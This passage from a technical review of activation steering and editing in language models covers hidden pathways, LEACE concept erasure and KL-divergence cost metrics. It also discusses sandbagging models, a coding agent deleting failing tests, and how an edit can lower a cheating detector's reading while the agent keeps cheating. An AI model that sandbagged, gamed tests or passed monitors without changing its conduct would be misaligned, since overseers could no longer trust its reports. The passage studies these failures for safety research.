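- Unit 1 computes 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5.
- Unit 2 computes h₂ − 0.5.
- Unit 3 computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄.

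The network answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise. The difference-of-means vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the B states should turn them into A states.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
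| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits work, but the one in the fifth row works only through unit 3, which is silent on every natural state.

Grant and colleagues note that the effect disappears if we move the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, and they take this as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural region. The test does not clearly show this, because the same repair also cancels the edit that worked through unit 1, which natural A states do use. For both edited states, the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, where all three units are silent. The repair fails because the average of two A states is not itself an A state in this network.

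Whether a hidden pathway does harm depends on the purpose of the edit. It misleads a researcher who wants to know how the model normally recognises A, but it may not matter to a developer who only needs the answer A.

The developer should also care whether the edit changes behaviour only in some contexts. To show how this can happen, Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a context-dependent number, c. The score for A is now unit 1 plus unit 2 plus half of unit 3, the score for B is always 0.25, and the score for C is unit 3 plus c minus 1. Ties go to A. In the state that relies on unit 3, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5, so the answer is A until c passes 0.75 and C after that. No natural state gives C unless c is above 1.25. A developer who tested the edit only with c below 0.75 would see nothing wrong.

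The equivalent for a coding agent is an edit that looks harmless in every test repository but changes the agent's behavior in an untested one. Grant and colleagues recommend testing edits in varied contexts, but testing every context is infeasible.

### Training an edit to stay closer to natural states

Their partial remedy is to penalise unnatural states while DAS learns its coordinates. For each edit, they collect natural activations that already have the values the edited state should have, and average them to get a target t. If x is the edited activation, the added penalty is

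½‖x − t‖² − ½cos(x, t),

multiplied by a weight ε. It is small when x is close to the target and points the same way.

On a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edits less accurate. Grant and colleagues also trained on a version of the penalty alone, using artificial data with ten classes. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while the success rate stayed above 99 per cent. The edits also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 runs, the distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on those classes, although the runs mixed three kinds of training that may differ in other ways.

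This modestly supports keeping edited states natural, in a setting where the right target was always available. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

### Looking natural and working the wrong way

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural states reveals hidden pathways. They planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. These pathways do nothing on the test prompts but can respond when an edit pushes later activations out of their usual range. Switching them off shows exactly which edits depended on them. The edits were meant to switch a verb between "is" and "are" or a pronoun between "he" and "she".

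Liu and Chen tested whether, among edits that gave the intended answer, those that relied on a planted pathway were further from natural states. They scored each distance measure by how often it ranked such an edit as further away than a genuine success, so guessing would score 0.5. Distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task across all models and kinds of planted pathway, and at most 0.62 on the other task.

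Scores below 0.5 mean that the edits relying on a hidden pathway were usually the closer ones. Liu and Chen suggest that such a pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger edit.

When they included edits that failed, distance was better at identifying edits in which a pathway supplied most of the decision, with scores between 0.53 and 0.84. So distance has some use as a general warning, but little for checking an edit that appears to work.

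A test further along in the model worked better. Liu and Chen held each later neuron within the range it covers in natural runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

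Liu and Chen also applied this test to the models without planted pathways. At most 0.8 per cent of the successes from standard edits depended on neurons outside their natural range, which suggests that these edits rarely rely on that kind of hidden pathway. The result is almost no evidence about unusual combinations, because the same test caught at most 2.6 per cent of those when they had been planted.

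### The validity-decay model

For steering, the most important question is whether unnatural states damage a model's abilities. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) cites several studies that found losses of accuracy and output quality under steering, but the size or direction of an edit could cause these losses as easily as its unnaturalness.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, offer a model of the link. They assume that natural states lie near a manifold, that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from that manifold, and that stronger steering moves activations further away on average. Reliability at steering strength m, for positive m, is then

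D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L)^(−p).

Here m₊ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, and L and p determine how fast reliability falls. Negative strengths have a separate set of these three parameters.

With m₊ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, the reliability D(m) is 0.8 at strength 1, 0.5 at strength 2 and 0.2 at strength 4. The model multiplies this reliability by the pull towards the target concept, which grows in proportion to m. If the pull starts from zero, the net effect at those strengths is 0.8, 1 and 0.8, so increasing the strength beyond 2 weakens the intended effect.

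Xu and colleagues measure the probabilities of two prepared answers to each prompt, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. "Preference" is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. "Utility" is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives either answer. If the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01, preference is 1.10 and utility is −3.18. If steering changes them to 0.009 and 0.001, preference rises to 2.20 and utility falls to −4.60.

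The fitted curves match these measurements closely, with R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.95 in most settings. For steering vectors, the utility curves also fit results on new prompts well, with R² of at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases.

None of this tests the manifold.

Xu and colleagues do not measure how far a steered activation is from natural ones. Their utility curve has eight adjustable numbers, and utility peaks near zero and falls on both sides, so the curve would probably fit well whatever caused the fall. Utility would also drop if the model switched to a third answer that was just as good. A real test would be whether directions that stay near natural states for longer also have larger fitted values of L.

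Two of their other results do not fit the explanation well. Slight steering sometimes raised utility, which they suggest may be because the unedited activation does not lie exactly on the manifold. But an unedited activation is natural by definition, so "manifold" here must mean the states that later layers handle best, not the natural states. Their own steering method, SPLIT, also preserves utility without reference to natural states. It trains the vector to keep both prepared answers probable while widening the gap between them. On one benchmark with Gemma-2-9B, its combined score for concept, instructions and fluency was 1.65 out of 2, against 1.56 for the next best vector.

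Wurgaft and colleagues provide better evidence of a link between natural activations and natural outputs. Besides steering along a curve through natural states, they took a natural sequence of output probabilities, such as one that passes through the weekdays in order, and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found lay along a path that resembled the natural curve. This suggests that, at least for simple ordered concepts, natural activations produce natural outputs, and a search for activations that produce natural outputs finds ones that resemble natural activations.

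### The cost of correlated attributes

Even if unnatural states were usually harmful, keeping states natural would have a drawback. Some attributes tend to occur together in natural states, so an edit that keeps the state natural may have to change several of them. For example, if a coding agent's honest reports are mostly short, moving its activations towards those of honest reports may also shorten its answers.

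In the earlier example, the state (6, 1) was unnatural but behaved exactly like (6, 3). Moving it to (2, 1) would make it natural but would change the model's behaviour, because later layers use the exact value of the first entry.

One reply is to use a target like Grant and colleagues', which averages only natural states that have the intended value of every listed variable. A developer could then specify honest reports of the usual length, but would need to know which attributes to hold fixed and have examples with the right combination.

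Another reply is that later layers sometimes depend on the correlation. Grant and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the score h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, where h₁ and h₂ are always equal and cancel out. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 1. Changing only the second entry to 3 gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which scores −1 and reverses the decision. They think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but the example shows why an edit that changes fewer attributes isn't automatically safer.

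### When natural states offer no safe option

A plausible edit must end in a natural state, but there may be no natural state with the safe behaviour. *Activation Flow* (2026) deals with models that sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability. Such a model "provides no honest activations to fit", so there are none from which to build a region or a curve. The method instead starts from the model's sandbagging activations and the correct answers, and gradually builds one shift, shared by several activations, that moves the model's outputs to those answers.

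A defender of plausibility can reply that a sample without honest states doesn't prove that the model has none. Other prompts might produce them, and states from similar tasks might serve as a guide, so both are worth trying first. If they fail, a strict rule against leaving the natural region would forbid every edit that works. It is then more sensible to weaken the rule and allow edits that go no further outside the region than necessary.

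Natural states can also be unsafe. When an agent deletes a failing test without any steering, every activation behind that decision is natural. A method that moves activations towards common states could even make things worse if cheating is common in that situation.

I think the right reply is that an edit's safety has to come from the effect we require of it, and that plausibility only helps to choose among the edits that achieve that effect.

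### Passing the detector without changing the behaviour

The shortest edit can lower a detector's reading without stopping the unsafe behaviour. Suppose every natural state has two equal entries, and the agent cheats when the second is above 5. A probe that reads only the first entry will detect cheating perfectly on natural states. If the state is (8, 8) and the probe's reading must fall to 4, the shortest edit gives (4, 8), and the agent still cheats. The natural state with that reading is (4, 4). Reaching it takes an edit of length 5.7 instead of 4, but stops the cheating.

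The correlations that make plausible edits change more can also protect against a detector that measures the wrong thing, but only while those correlations hold. If the agent sometimes cheats in states with a low reading, an edit can produce one of those natural states without stopping the cheating.

Someone who prefers short edits can reply that the requirement was at fault. If it had been about the agent's conduct, (4, 8) would not have met it. Training new probes during the edit, as MANCE does, would also help, because a new probe could find the second entry. But a requirement on conduct covers only the situations that somebody tests, and a search for the easiest way to meet it may still find a shortcut.

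Liu and Chen saw this happen when they let DAS search a model with planted pathways that push neurons out of range. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 per cent of the search's successes relied mainly on those pathways. On GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in the later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. The penalty didn't help when they barred the search from the directions that the model normally uses. The search then succeeded less often, but at least 92 per cent of its remaining successes still went through the planted pathways.

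## Closeness of the model's predictions

An edit matters only if it changes what the model writes, so we can measure its size by the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the edit. This measure ignores the length of the edit vector and whether the edited activation looks natural. For small edits, the divergence fits the same formula as the earlier distances, but the matrix M comes from the model's later layers instead of from a sample of activations.

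### From an edit to a change in probability

Suppose an edit raises the score of token i by aᵢ, and the token's original probability is pᵢ. The model turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. The new probability is therefore pᵢ exp(aᵢ), divided by the sum of these products over all tokens. Putting this into the definition of the divergence gives

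ln(Σ pᵢ exp(aᵢ)) − Σ pᵢaᵢ.

When an edit changes the token scores only slightly, the divergence between the old and new predictions is close to half the variance of those changes, with each token weighted by its probability. If the model gives "pass" and "fail" 50 per cent each and an edit raises the score of "pass" by 0.2, the two changes are 0.2 and 0. Their average is 0.1 and their variance is 0.01, so the estimate is 0.005. The exact divergence is 0.00499. If the model had given "pass" 99 per cent, the same change in score would produce a divergence of only about 0.0002, because it would change the probabilities much less.

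Two matrices connect the scores to the edit δ. The Jacobian, J, describes how the later layers pass the edit on. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final vector changes with entry j of the edited activation, so a small edit moves the final vector by about Jδ. H describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to that movement. The model has a fixed list of weights for each token, which it multiplies by the final vector to get the token's score. H is the covariance matrix of those lists, with each token weighted by its current probability, so it is large in directions that separate the tokens the model is choosing between. The variance of the score changes is (Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ), and the divergence is therefore approximately

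½δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ.

Wang and colleagues call G the pullback Fisher metric. H is the Fisher information, and J pulls it back to the edited layer.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compares this approximation with the actual divergence for very small edits to 11 models. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of actual to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

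The approximation is less accurate for larger edits. In the earlier example, raising the probability of "pass" from 50 to 90 per cent requires raising its score by about 2.2. For an edit of that size, the approximation gives 0.60, while the exact value is 0.51.

### Same activations, different later layers

In the earlier two-entry example, the entries had variances of 4 and 0.25, and their sum had to rise by 2. Suppose H is the identity matrix, and the later layers double any change to the first entry and pass on any change to the second without scaling it. G then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. If the later layers double changes to the second entry instead, the diagonal is 1 and 4.

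| Edit | Cheapest when M is | Cost with G = diag(4, 1) | Cost with G = diag(1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | I | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (0.12, 1.88) | Σ | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| (1.88, 0.12) | Σ⁻¹ | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| (0.4, 1.6) | diag(4, 1) | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| (1.6, 0.4) | diag(1, 4) | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The activations, their covariance matrix and the required effect are the same in both columns. With G = diag(4, 1), weighting by Σ comes close to the lowest possible cost and weighting by Σ⁻¹ does worst. With G = diag(1, 4), it is the other way round. Which distance on activations works better therefore depends on the later layers, and no amount of data about the activations could settle it. (Costs this large are outside the range of the approximation, but asking for a tenth of the effect would divide every cost by 100 and keep the order.)

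Real models' predictions are far more sensitive to changes in some directions of activation space than in others. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries, Wang and colleagues found that the effective number of directions that change the prediction was about 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In two models with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 entries per activation, the number was between 3 and 6, although that calculation kept only the 50 strongest directions.

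An edit along most of the other directions can be very long and still barely change the next token. Without a correction, the formula would favour such edits, even though they are far outside the range where it can be trusted. Wang and colleagues therefore replace G with G + αI, which also penalises the edit's ordinary length. This brings back some of the dependence on coordinates that KL divergence avoids. When Picozzi changed the coordinates and converted the added term to match, the formula gave almost exactly the same edit. Adding I in the new coordinates instead of the converted term gave a substantially different edit.

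G also covers only the prediction at the edited token's position. An edit along a direction that doesn't change this prediction may still affect later tokens through attention.

### What counts as off-target

The total divergence includes the change the developer wanted. Suppose a developer wants a model to write "runs" instead of "run". Before the edit, the model gives "run" a probability of 50 per cent, "runs" 30 per cent and two unrelated words 10 per cent each. Afterwards, it gives "run" 10 per cent, "runs" 70 per cent and the unrelated words 15 and 5 per cent. The total divergence is 0.58, of which 0.55 comes from the intended shift from "run" to "runs" and 0.03 from the unrelated words.

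Wang and colleagues separate off-target changes from the wanted change by deleting all the verb forms that define the concept, rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and measuring the divergence between the rescaled distributions before and after the edit. In the example, the unrelated words go from 50 and 50 per cent to 75 and 25, which gives a divergence of 0.14. They also prove that if every verb has the same odds between its two forms, the edit with the smallest total divergence also has the smallest off-target divergence, to the accuracy of the approximation. This is because the required effect then fixes the wanted part of the total, so only the rest can vary.

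This measure misses some changes. "Run", "runs", "walk" and "walks" are all concept tokens, so an edit that replaces "run" with "walks" meets the requirement and has no off-target divergence, even though it changes the meaning. Rescaling also hides any change in the unrelated words' total probability.

Wang and colleagues argue that these omissions are minor when the concept tokens have a small share of the probability, and write that this share is small throughout their tests. The second claim contradicts their selection rule, which kept a context only if the model's three most likely next tokens were all concept tokens and together had at least 70 per cent of the probability. The part they report therefore has a weight of at most 0.3 in the total divergence.

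### Results for verb forms

The FishBack method starts from the current activation, finds a direction from G and q, takes a short step, and repeats this up to 30 times. On GPT-2 Small, it recomputes G exactly at every step. On the larger models, it estimates J once per edit, using about 280 partial runs of the model.

The tests cover three changes to a verb ("run" to "runs", "running" or "ran") in passages of web text. Each method had to raise the new form's share of the two forms' combined probability to 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues compared off-target divergence only where both methods reached the same target in the same passage. The table gives the median ratio of the other method's divergence to FishBack's, so values above 1 favour FishBack. The figures for the larger models exclude each model's deepest layer.

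| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means over many pairs (CAA) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Difference between one pair of prompts (ActAdd) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Directions from probes (ITI) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| A trained edit (ReFT) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| A fitted affine map (Representation Surgery) | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| FishBack with every direction weighted equally | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
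| The best of the five other methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The comparison with the equal-weight version is the most informative because both versions use the same q, and only one adds a correction from G. The gains in this comparison are moderate and vary a lot between cases. Against CAA on GPT-2 Small, FishBack did worse in 31 per cent of cases.

Comparing the methods only on targets they all reached probably makes the weaker ones look better than they are. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, ActAdd reached only 13 per cent of the targets, and these were presumably the easy ones. On Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached 68 to 75 per cent, and its equal-weight version reached 23 to 36 per cent.

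These results don't test the closed-form edit itself.

The solved direction can have such a small component along q that reaching the target would take impractically large steps. Wang and colleagues therefore keep only the part perpendicular to q and combine it with q so that every step has a fixed cosine with q, 0.3 on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 on the larger models. On the larger models, the solved directions had median cosines with q of 0.68 to 0.87, so the fixed rule turned the edit further from q than the formula recommends. In the two-entry example with G = diag(4, 1), a cosine of 0.5 gives an edit of about (−0.73, 2.73), which measures 4.8 under G and is worse than the equal-weight edit. FishBack still beat its equal-weight version in most cases, which suggests that turning away from steep directions helps, though turning by the recommended amount might help more.

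FishBack's advantage changes with depth. Each layer had up to 18 comparisons, one for each combination of verb form and rival method. On Llama-3-8B, FishBack was significantly better in 15 of 17 at layer 8, 10 of 18 at layer 16 and 1 of 18 at layer 24. On Qwen3-8B, it was significantly better in 15 of 18 at layer 6, all 18 at layer 18 and 2 of 18 at layer 27. On GPT-2 Small, the advantage instead grew with depth, from 10 of 16 at layer 3 to all 18 at layer 11.

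Wang and colleagues attribute the decline in the larger models to G becoming more even with depth. If G weighted every direction equally, FishBack and its equal-weight version would be the same. The ratio between the largest and smallest weights does fall with depth, by a factor of 40 on Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3-8B, however, it is about 4,000 at layer 16 and 3,900 at layer 24, a change too small to explain why the advantage disappeared between those layers.

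They also tried using H alone at earlier layers, treating the activation there as the final vector. On the larger models, the resulting direction was close to q and reached at most 37 per cent of the targets. On GPT-2 Small, it usually did more off-target damage than weighting every direction equally. Knowing the output's sensitivity is therefore little help without also knowing how the later layers transform the edit.

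### Predicting the penalty for ignoring G

For a given effect, we can calculate in advance how many times as much divergence an equal-weight edit should cause as one that uses G. In the example with G = diag(4, 1), the ratio is 2.5/1.6, or about 1.56. Picozzi calculated this ratio before making each edit, then adjusted both edits to have the same effect and measured their divergences. Across 3,515 measurements on 11 models, the measured ratio was typically 0.967 times the predicted one.

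The prediction became less accurate as the edits grew. At the three sizes tested, from smallest to largest, the measured ratio averaged 0.92, 0.86 and 0.76 times the prediction. G still helped with the largest edits, but less than the local calculation predicted.

One remedy is to recompute G after each short step, as FishBack does on GPT-2 Small. With this change, equal-weight edits accumulated between 11 and 127 times as much divergence as edits that used G. These ratios are much larger than those for FishBack, perhaps partly because Picozzi changes the log-odds between two prepared answers. If the model was unlikely to give either answer, an edit can change those odds with almost no divergence, while an equal-weight edit still disturbs the model's other predictions. The largest change in log-odds in this test was also only 0.4, enough to move an even choice between two answers to about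 60 per cent.

G can also rank edits chosen for other reasons. Picozzi made 303 edits, each setting one feature of a sparse autoencoder to zero. The estimate ½δᵀGδ ranked these edits in almost the same order as their actual divergences, with a rank correlation of 0.997. Ranking them by how strongly each feature had been active gave a correlation of 0.896.

### From one token to a whole response

The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over the text that the edited model writes before that position. The result depends on which text we average over. A divergence of 0.01 is tiny for one token, but at that rate a response of 500 tokens has a total divergence of 5.

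Suppose an edit raises the probability of "pass" from 50 to 90 per cent and lowers that of "fail" from 50 to 10. With the edited distribution first, the divergence at this token is 0.37. Suppose the divergence at the next token is 1 after "pass" and 0.02 after "fail". The edited model writes "pass" nine times out of ten, so the total is 0.37 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 1.27. Using text written by the original model would give only 0.37 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.88.

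Entesari and colleagues address this problem with a method called MISVO. They add a separate edit uₜ at each position t, just before the model computes its scores. No layers remain after the edit, so J is the identity matrix and H alone measures the edit's size. The edit can affect later text only through the tokens the model then chooses.

For each prompt, MISVO starts with no edits and repeats the following steps:

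1. Sample a batch of responses from the edited model and score them with an external evaluator.
2. At each position, move the edit towards tokens that appeared in responses with above-average scores, and away from those in the others.
3. Subtract a multiple of F̄ₜuₜ, where F̄ₜ is H averaged over the texts that the unedited model wrote in the first batch.

The last step is the Fisher penalty. It pulls the edit back in proportion to its effect on the probabilities.

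The penalty treats each position separately and uses the original model's text, so it isn't obvious that it limits the divergence of a whole response. Entesari and colleagues prove a connection for small edits. The true divergence rises with uₜ at the rate F̄ₜuₜ, plus an error no longer than

C₁‖uₜ‖² + C₂‖uₜ‖ Σ_{τ<t}‖u_τ‖ + B³ Σ_{τ>t}‖u_τ‖².

Here B is the largest factor by which the model's final weights can stretch a vector, C₁ is 3B³, and C₂ is B³ times the square root of the vocabulary size. The terms account for the change in H as the probabilities move, the different text before position t, and the effect of the token at t on everything after it. Halving every edit halves the penalty's pull and reduces the bound on the error to a quarter, so the penalty becomes accurate as the edits shrink.

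MISVO's edits are far from small enough. In one test their combined length averaged 340, so the last term includes squared lengths totaling more than 100,000. The bound is therefore almost certainly much larger than the quantity it is supposed to correct. Entesari and colleagues accept that the bound guarantees nothing for large edits, so the experiments have to show whether the penalty works.

The experiments compare MISVO with two other ways of finding a high-scoring response. Best-of-N samples the same number of responses from the unedited model and keeps the best one. AISP, an earlier method, searches for edits in the same place as MISVO by trying random changes and favouring those with higher scores. A model of human preferences scores the writing tasks, and the score for coding tasks is the percentage of tests passed.

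| Task and model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, LFM2.5-1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| Writing, Gemma3-4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Writing, Llama-3-8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Writing, Phi-4 (14B) | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| Coding, LFM2.5-1.2B | 70.3 | 67.5 | 73.9 |
| Coding, Gemma3-4B | 73.9 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| Coding, Llama-3-8B | 73.3 | 70.8 | 73.3 |

For coding, the AISP column shows the better of two settings. Entesari and colleagues count MISVO as best in six of the seven settings, but in one of those it ties with Best-of-N. Each figure is the score that the evaluator used to guide the search gave to the best of 256 or 1,024 responses. Readers can infer little from it about the edited model's typical response, or about whether the best response scored highly only because of a weakness in the evaluator.

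A separate test on 100 writing prompts with LFM2.5-1.2B also measured divergence, summed over the positions in text written by the original model:

| Method | Score | Combined length of edits | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| The same search with no penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Penalty on the squared length of the edits | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| Penalty on the divergence, estimated from samples | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
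| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | none | none |

The Fisher penalty cut the divergence by more than two-thirds compared with no penalty, without lowering the score. AISP's edits were more than five times as long as those of the search without a penalty, but their divergence was less than twice as large. Length is therefore a poor guide to divergence across methods.

The test doesn't show that the Fisher penalty is better than a penalty on length. The length penalty was evidently too strong, since it left very small edits and a score below Best-of-N. A weaker one might have matched MISVO's score with a similar divergence. Dividing the divergence by the squared length gives about 0.0004 for both penalties, so there is no sign that the Fisher penalty found directions that cause less divergence for an edit of the same length. However, the edits differ too much in size for this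 to be conclusive. A proper comparison would adjust both penalties until the scores matched.

Measuring divergence on the original model's text has the weakness shown by the "pass" and "fail" example. If the edits lead the model to write unusual text, and disturb the model further on that text, this measurement misses the further disturbance.

### One edit for many prompts

G depends on the prompt, because both J and the current probabilities do. Suppose G is diag(4, 1) for one prompt and diag(1, 4) for another. The best edit for the first prompt, (0.4, 1.6), changes the predictions by 1.6 on that prompt and 5.2 on the other, an average of 3.4. Averaging the two matrices gives diag(2.5, 2.5), for which the best edit is (1, 1). This edit changes the predictions by 2.5 on each prompt.

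Picozzi uses this kind of averaging to build a single edit for many prompts. For each objective, such as less sycophancy, Picozzi computes the direction of the wanted change from four prompts and the average G from four others, the reference prompts. Picozzi then adds the same edit to eight new prompts. Across four models, the edit moved the average preference on the new prompts in the intended direction in all 24 settings. On continuations of the reference prompts, equal-weight edits with the same effect caused roughly three to six times as much divergence as this edit.

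The wanted effect therefore carried over to new prompts, but this doesn't show that the protection did. Picozzi measured the divergence on continuations of the same four prompts that supplied the average G. The continuations were also fixed in advance, so the test didn't measure drift in text that the edited model writes itself. Four prompts are a very small sample of what a deployed model receives, and a severe effect on a rare kind of prompt can barely change an average.

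A shared steering vector can also have opposite effects on different prompts. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, attribute this to steep directions, in which a tiny step changes the output a lot. They calculate how sharply the negative log-probability of a token that signals the wanted behaviour curves as the steering vector changes. The main part of this curvature is the average of G over prompts, multiplied by the square of the steering strength. They argue that the effect of a step in a steep direction depends on J, which varies between inputs, and not on the concept.

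For example, suppose the later layers multiply movement in one direction by 3 on one prompt and by −3 on another. A step of 0.5 raises the score by 1.5 on the first prompt and lowers it by 1.5 on the other. G contains the square of J, so it is equally large on both. In a flatter direction where the factor is 0.4 on both prompts, the same step raises the score by 0.2 each time, a weaker but consistent effect.

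Mathematically, a steep direction can still be reliable. If the factor were 3 on both prompts, the direction would be just as steep, and steering along it would work well. A high average G shows that the model responds strongly, but checking whether it responds consistently requires comparing J across prompts.

Azizi and colleagues propose subtracting the vector's projection on the 15 steepest directions, which they estimate from 12 prompts. If the vector v is (0.1, 0.5) and G is diag(100, 1), setting the first entry to zero shortens v by only 2 per cent but lowers the estimated change in the model's predictions, ½vᵀGv, from 0.625 to 0.125.

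This correction is blunter than the formula, which shrinks movement in each direction according to how much it changes the predictions. With G = diag(4, 1) in the two-entry example, removing the first entry and scaling up the second gives (0, 2). The change in predictions, measured using G, is then 2, compared with 2.5 for the equal-weight edit and a minimum possible value of 1.6. If the required score depended only on the first entry, the correction would remove all of the wanted effect.

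### Small divergences that matter

KL divergence weights tokens by their probability, regardless of their meaning. If an edit raises the probability that a coding agent chooses "fix" over "repair" from 50 to 90 per cent, the divergence is 0.51, though hardly anyone would notice the change. If another edit raises the probability of a command that deletes a test file from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the divergence is only about 0.0007. Yet over 1,000 independent opportunities, the chance that the agent issues the command at least once would rise from about 10 to 63 per cent.

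A developer can address a known danger of this kind in the requirement, for instance by forbidding any increase in the probability of that command. A small divergence gives little assurance against dangers that nobody has listed.

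## Changing a whole population of activations with one rule

Developers usually fit one rule on a sample of activations and apply it to every activation at the chosen layer, rather than working out a new edit for each one. If r(x) is the activation that the rule produces from x, the size of the edit is the average of (r(x) − x)ᵀM(r(x) − x) over the sample, where M again sets the weight of each direction. The required effect is now a condition on the whole sample, for instance that no linear probe can separate activations with a concept from those without it.

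### Removing every linear trace of a concept

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) requires that no linear probe predict a concept's label better than a constant guess. It proves that edited activations meet this condition exactly when those with the concept and those without it have the same average. If the averages are equal, a linear probe's average output is the same for both groups, because it depends only on the group's average activation. Under any convex penalty for errors, spreading the outputs around that average can't lower the expected penalty, so a constant guess does at least as well as any linear probe.

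Equal averages are equivalent to zero covariance between every entry of the activation and the label, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the cheapest rule of the form r(x) = Px + b that achieves this. For a single concept, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − g(x)σ, where g(x) = σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ).

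Here μ is the average activation and σ lists each entry's covariance with the label. Since σ points along the difference-of-means vector, LEACE moves activations along the usual steering direction. How far each activation moves depends on its component along a different direction, Σ⁻¹σ, which accounts for correlations between entries.

Suppose Σ is [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and σ is (0.5, 0). These four equally common states, adapted from an example by Belrose and colleagues, have exactly those covariances:

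| State | Label | After LEACE | After zeroing the first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, −1) | 1 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| (−2, −1) | 0 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

The formula gives g(x) = 2(x₁ − x₂), so LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). This moves every state by 1, so the average squared distance is 1. Ordinary directional ablation, which here sets the first entry to zero, also removes the concept, but it moves two of the states by 2, and its average squared distance is 2. LEACE has the smaller average because the second entry has no covariance with the label but does vary with the first entry, so LEACE can use it to restore part of what it removes from the first entry.

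### Why the choice of distance drops out

Belrose and colleagues prove that the same rule changes the activations least under every fixed M, including those for ordinary length and Mahalanobis distance. For a single edit, by contrast, using the covariance matrix as M and using its inverse led to opposite choices of edit.

The difference comes from the requirement. A single edit has to satisfy q·δ = ρ, which fixes only the total rise in the score. The entries can share that rise in any proportion, so putting more weight on one entry shifts more of the change to the others. Zero covariance is a separate requirement for each entry. In the worked case, the edit has to remove the first entry's covariance of 0.5 whatever that entry's weight, and changing the second entry can't help.

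Each row of P determines one entry of the edited activation, so each row is a separate minimisation problem. Multiplying the penalty for one row by ten doesn't change its best solution. If M also penalises combinations of entries, we can rotate the coordinates to remove those terms and apply the same argument.

The choice of M doesn't affect this result because the requirement covers every linear probe at once. Averaging over a population wouldn't remove the dependence on M by itself. If the rule only had to make one known probe, w·x, uninformative, the requirement would again fix a single number, and the smallest rule would move activations along M⁻¹w, just as the smallest single edit moves an activation along M⁻¹q.

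The theorem also requires M to be the same for every activation. Belrose and colleagues suggest thinking of M as a local approximation to a measure such as KL divergence, but the matrix G that approximates KL divergence changes from prompt to prompt. With G in place of M, errors on some activations count more than errors on others, which can change the best rule.

### How much damage the cheapest rule does

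To measure the damage to language models, Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer. They compared LEACE with SAL, an earlier method that removes the same linear traces by ordinary projection, without adjusting for correlations between entries. The table gives the models' prediction error in bits per byte of text:

| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
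|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
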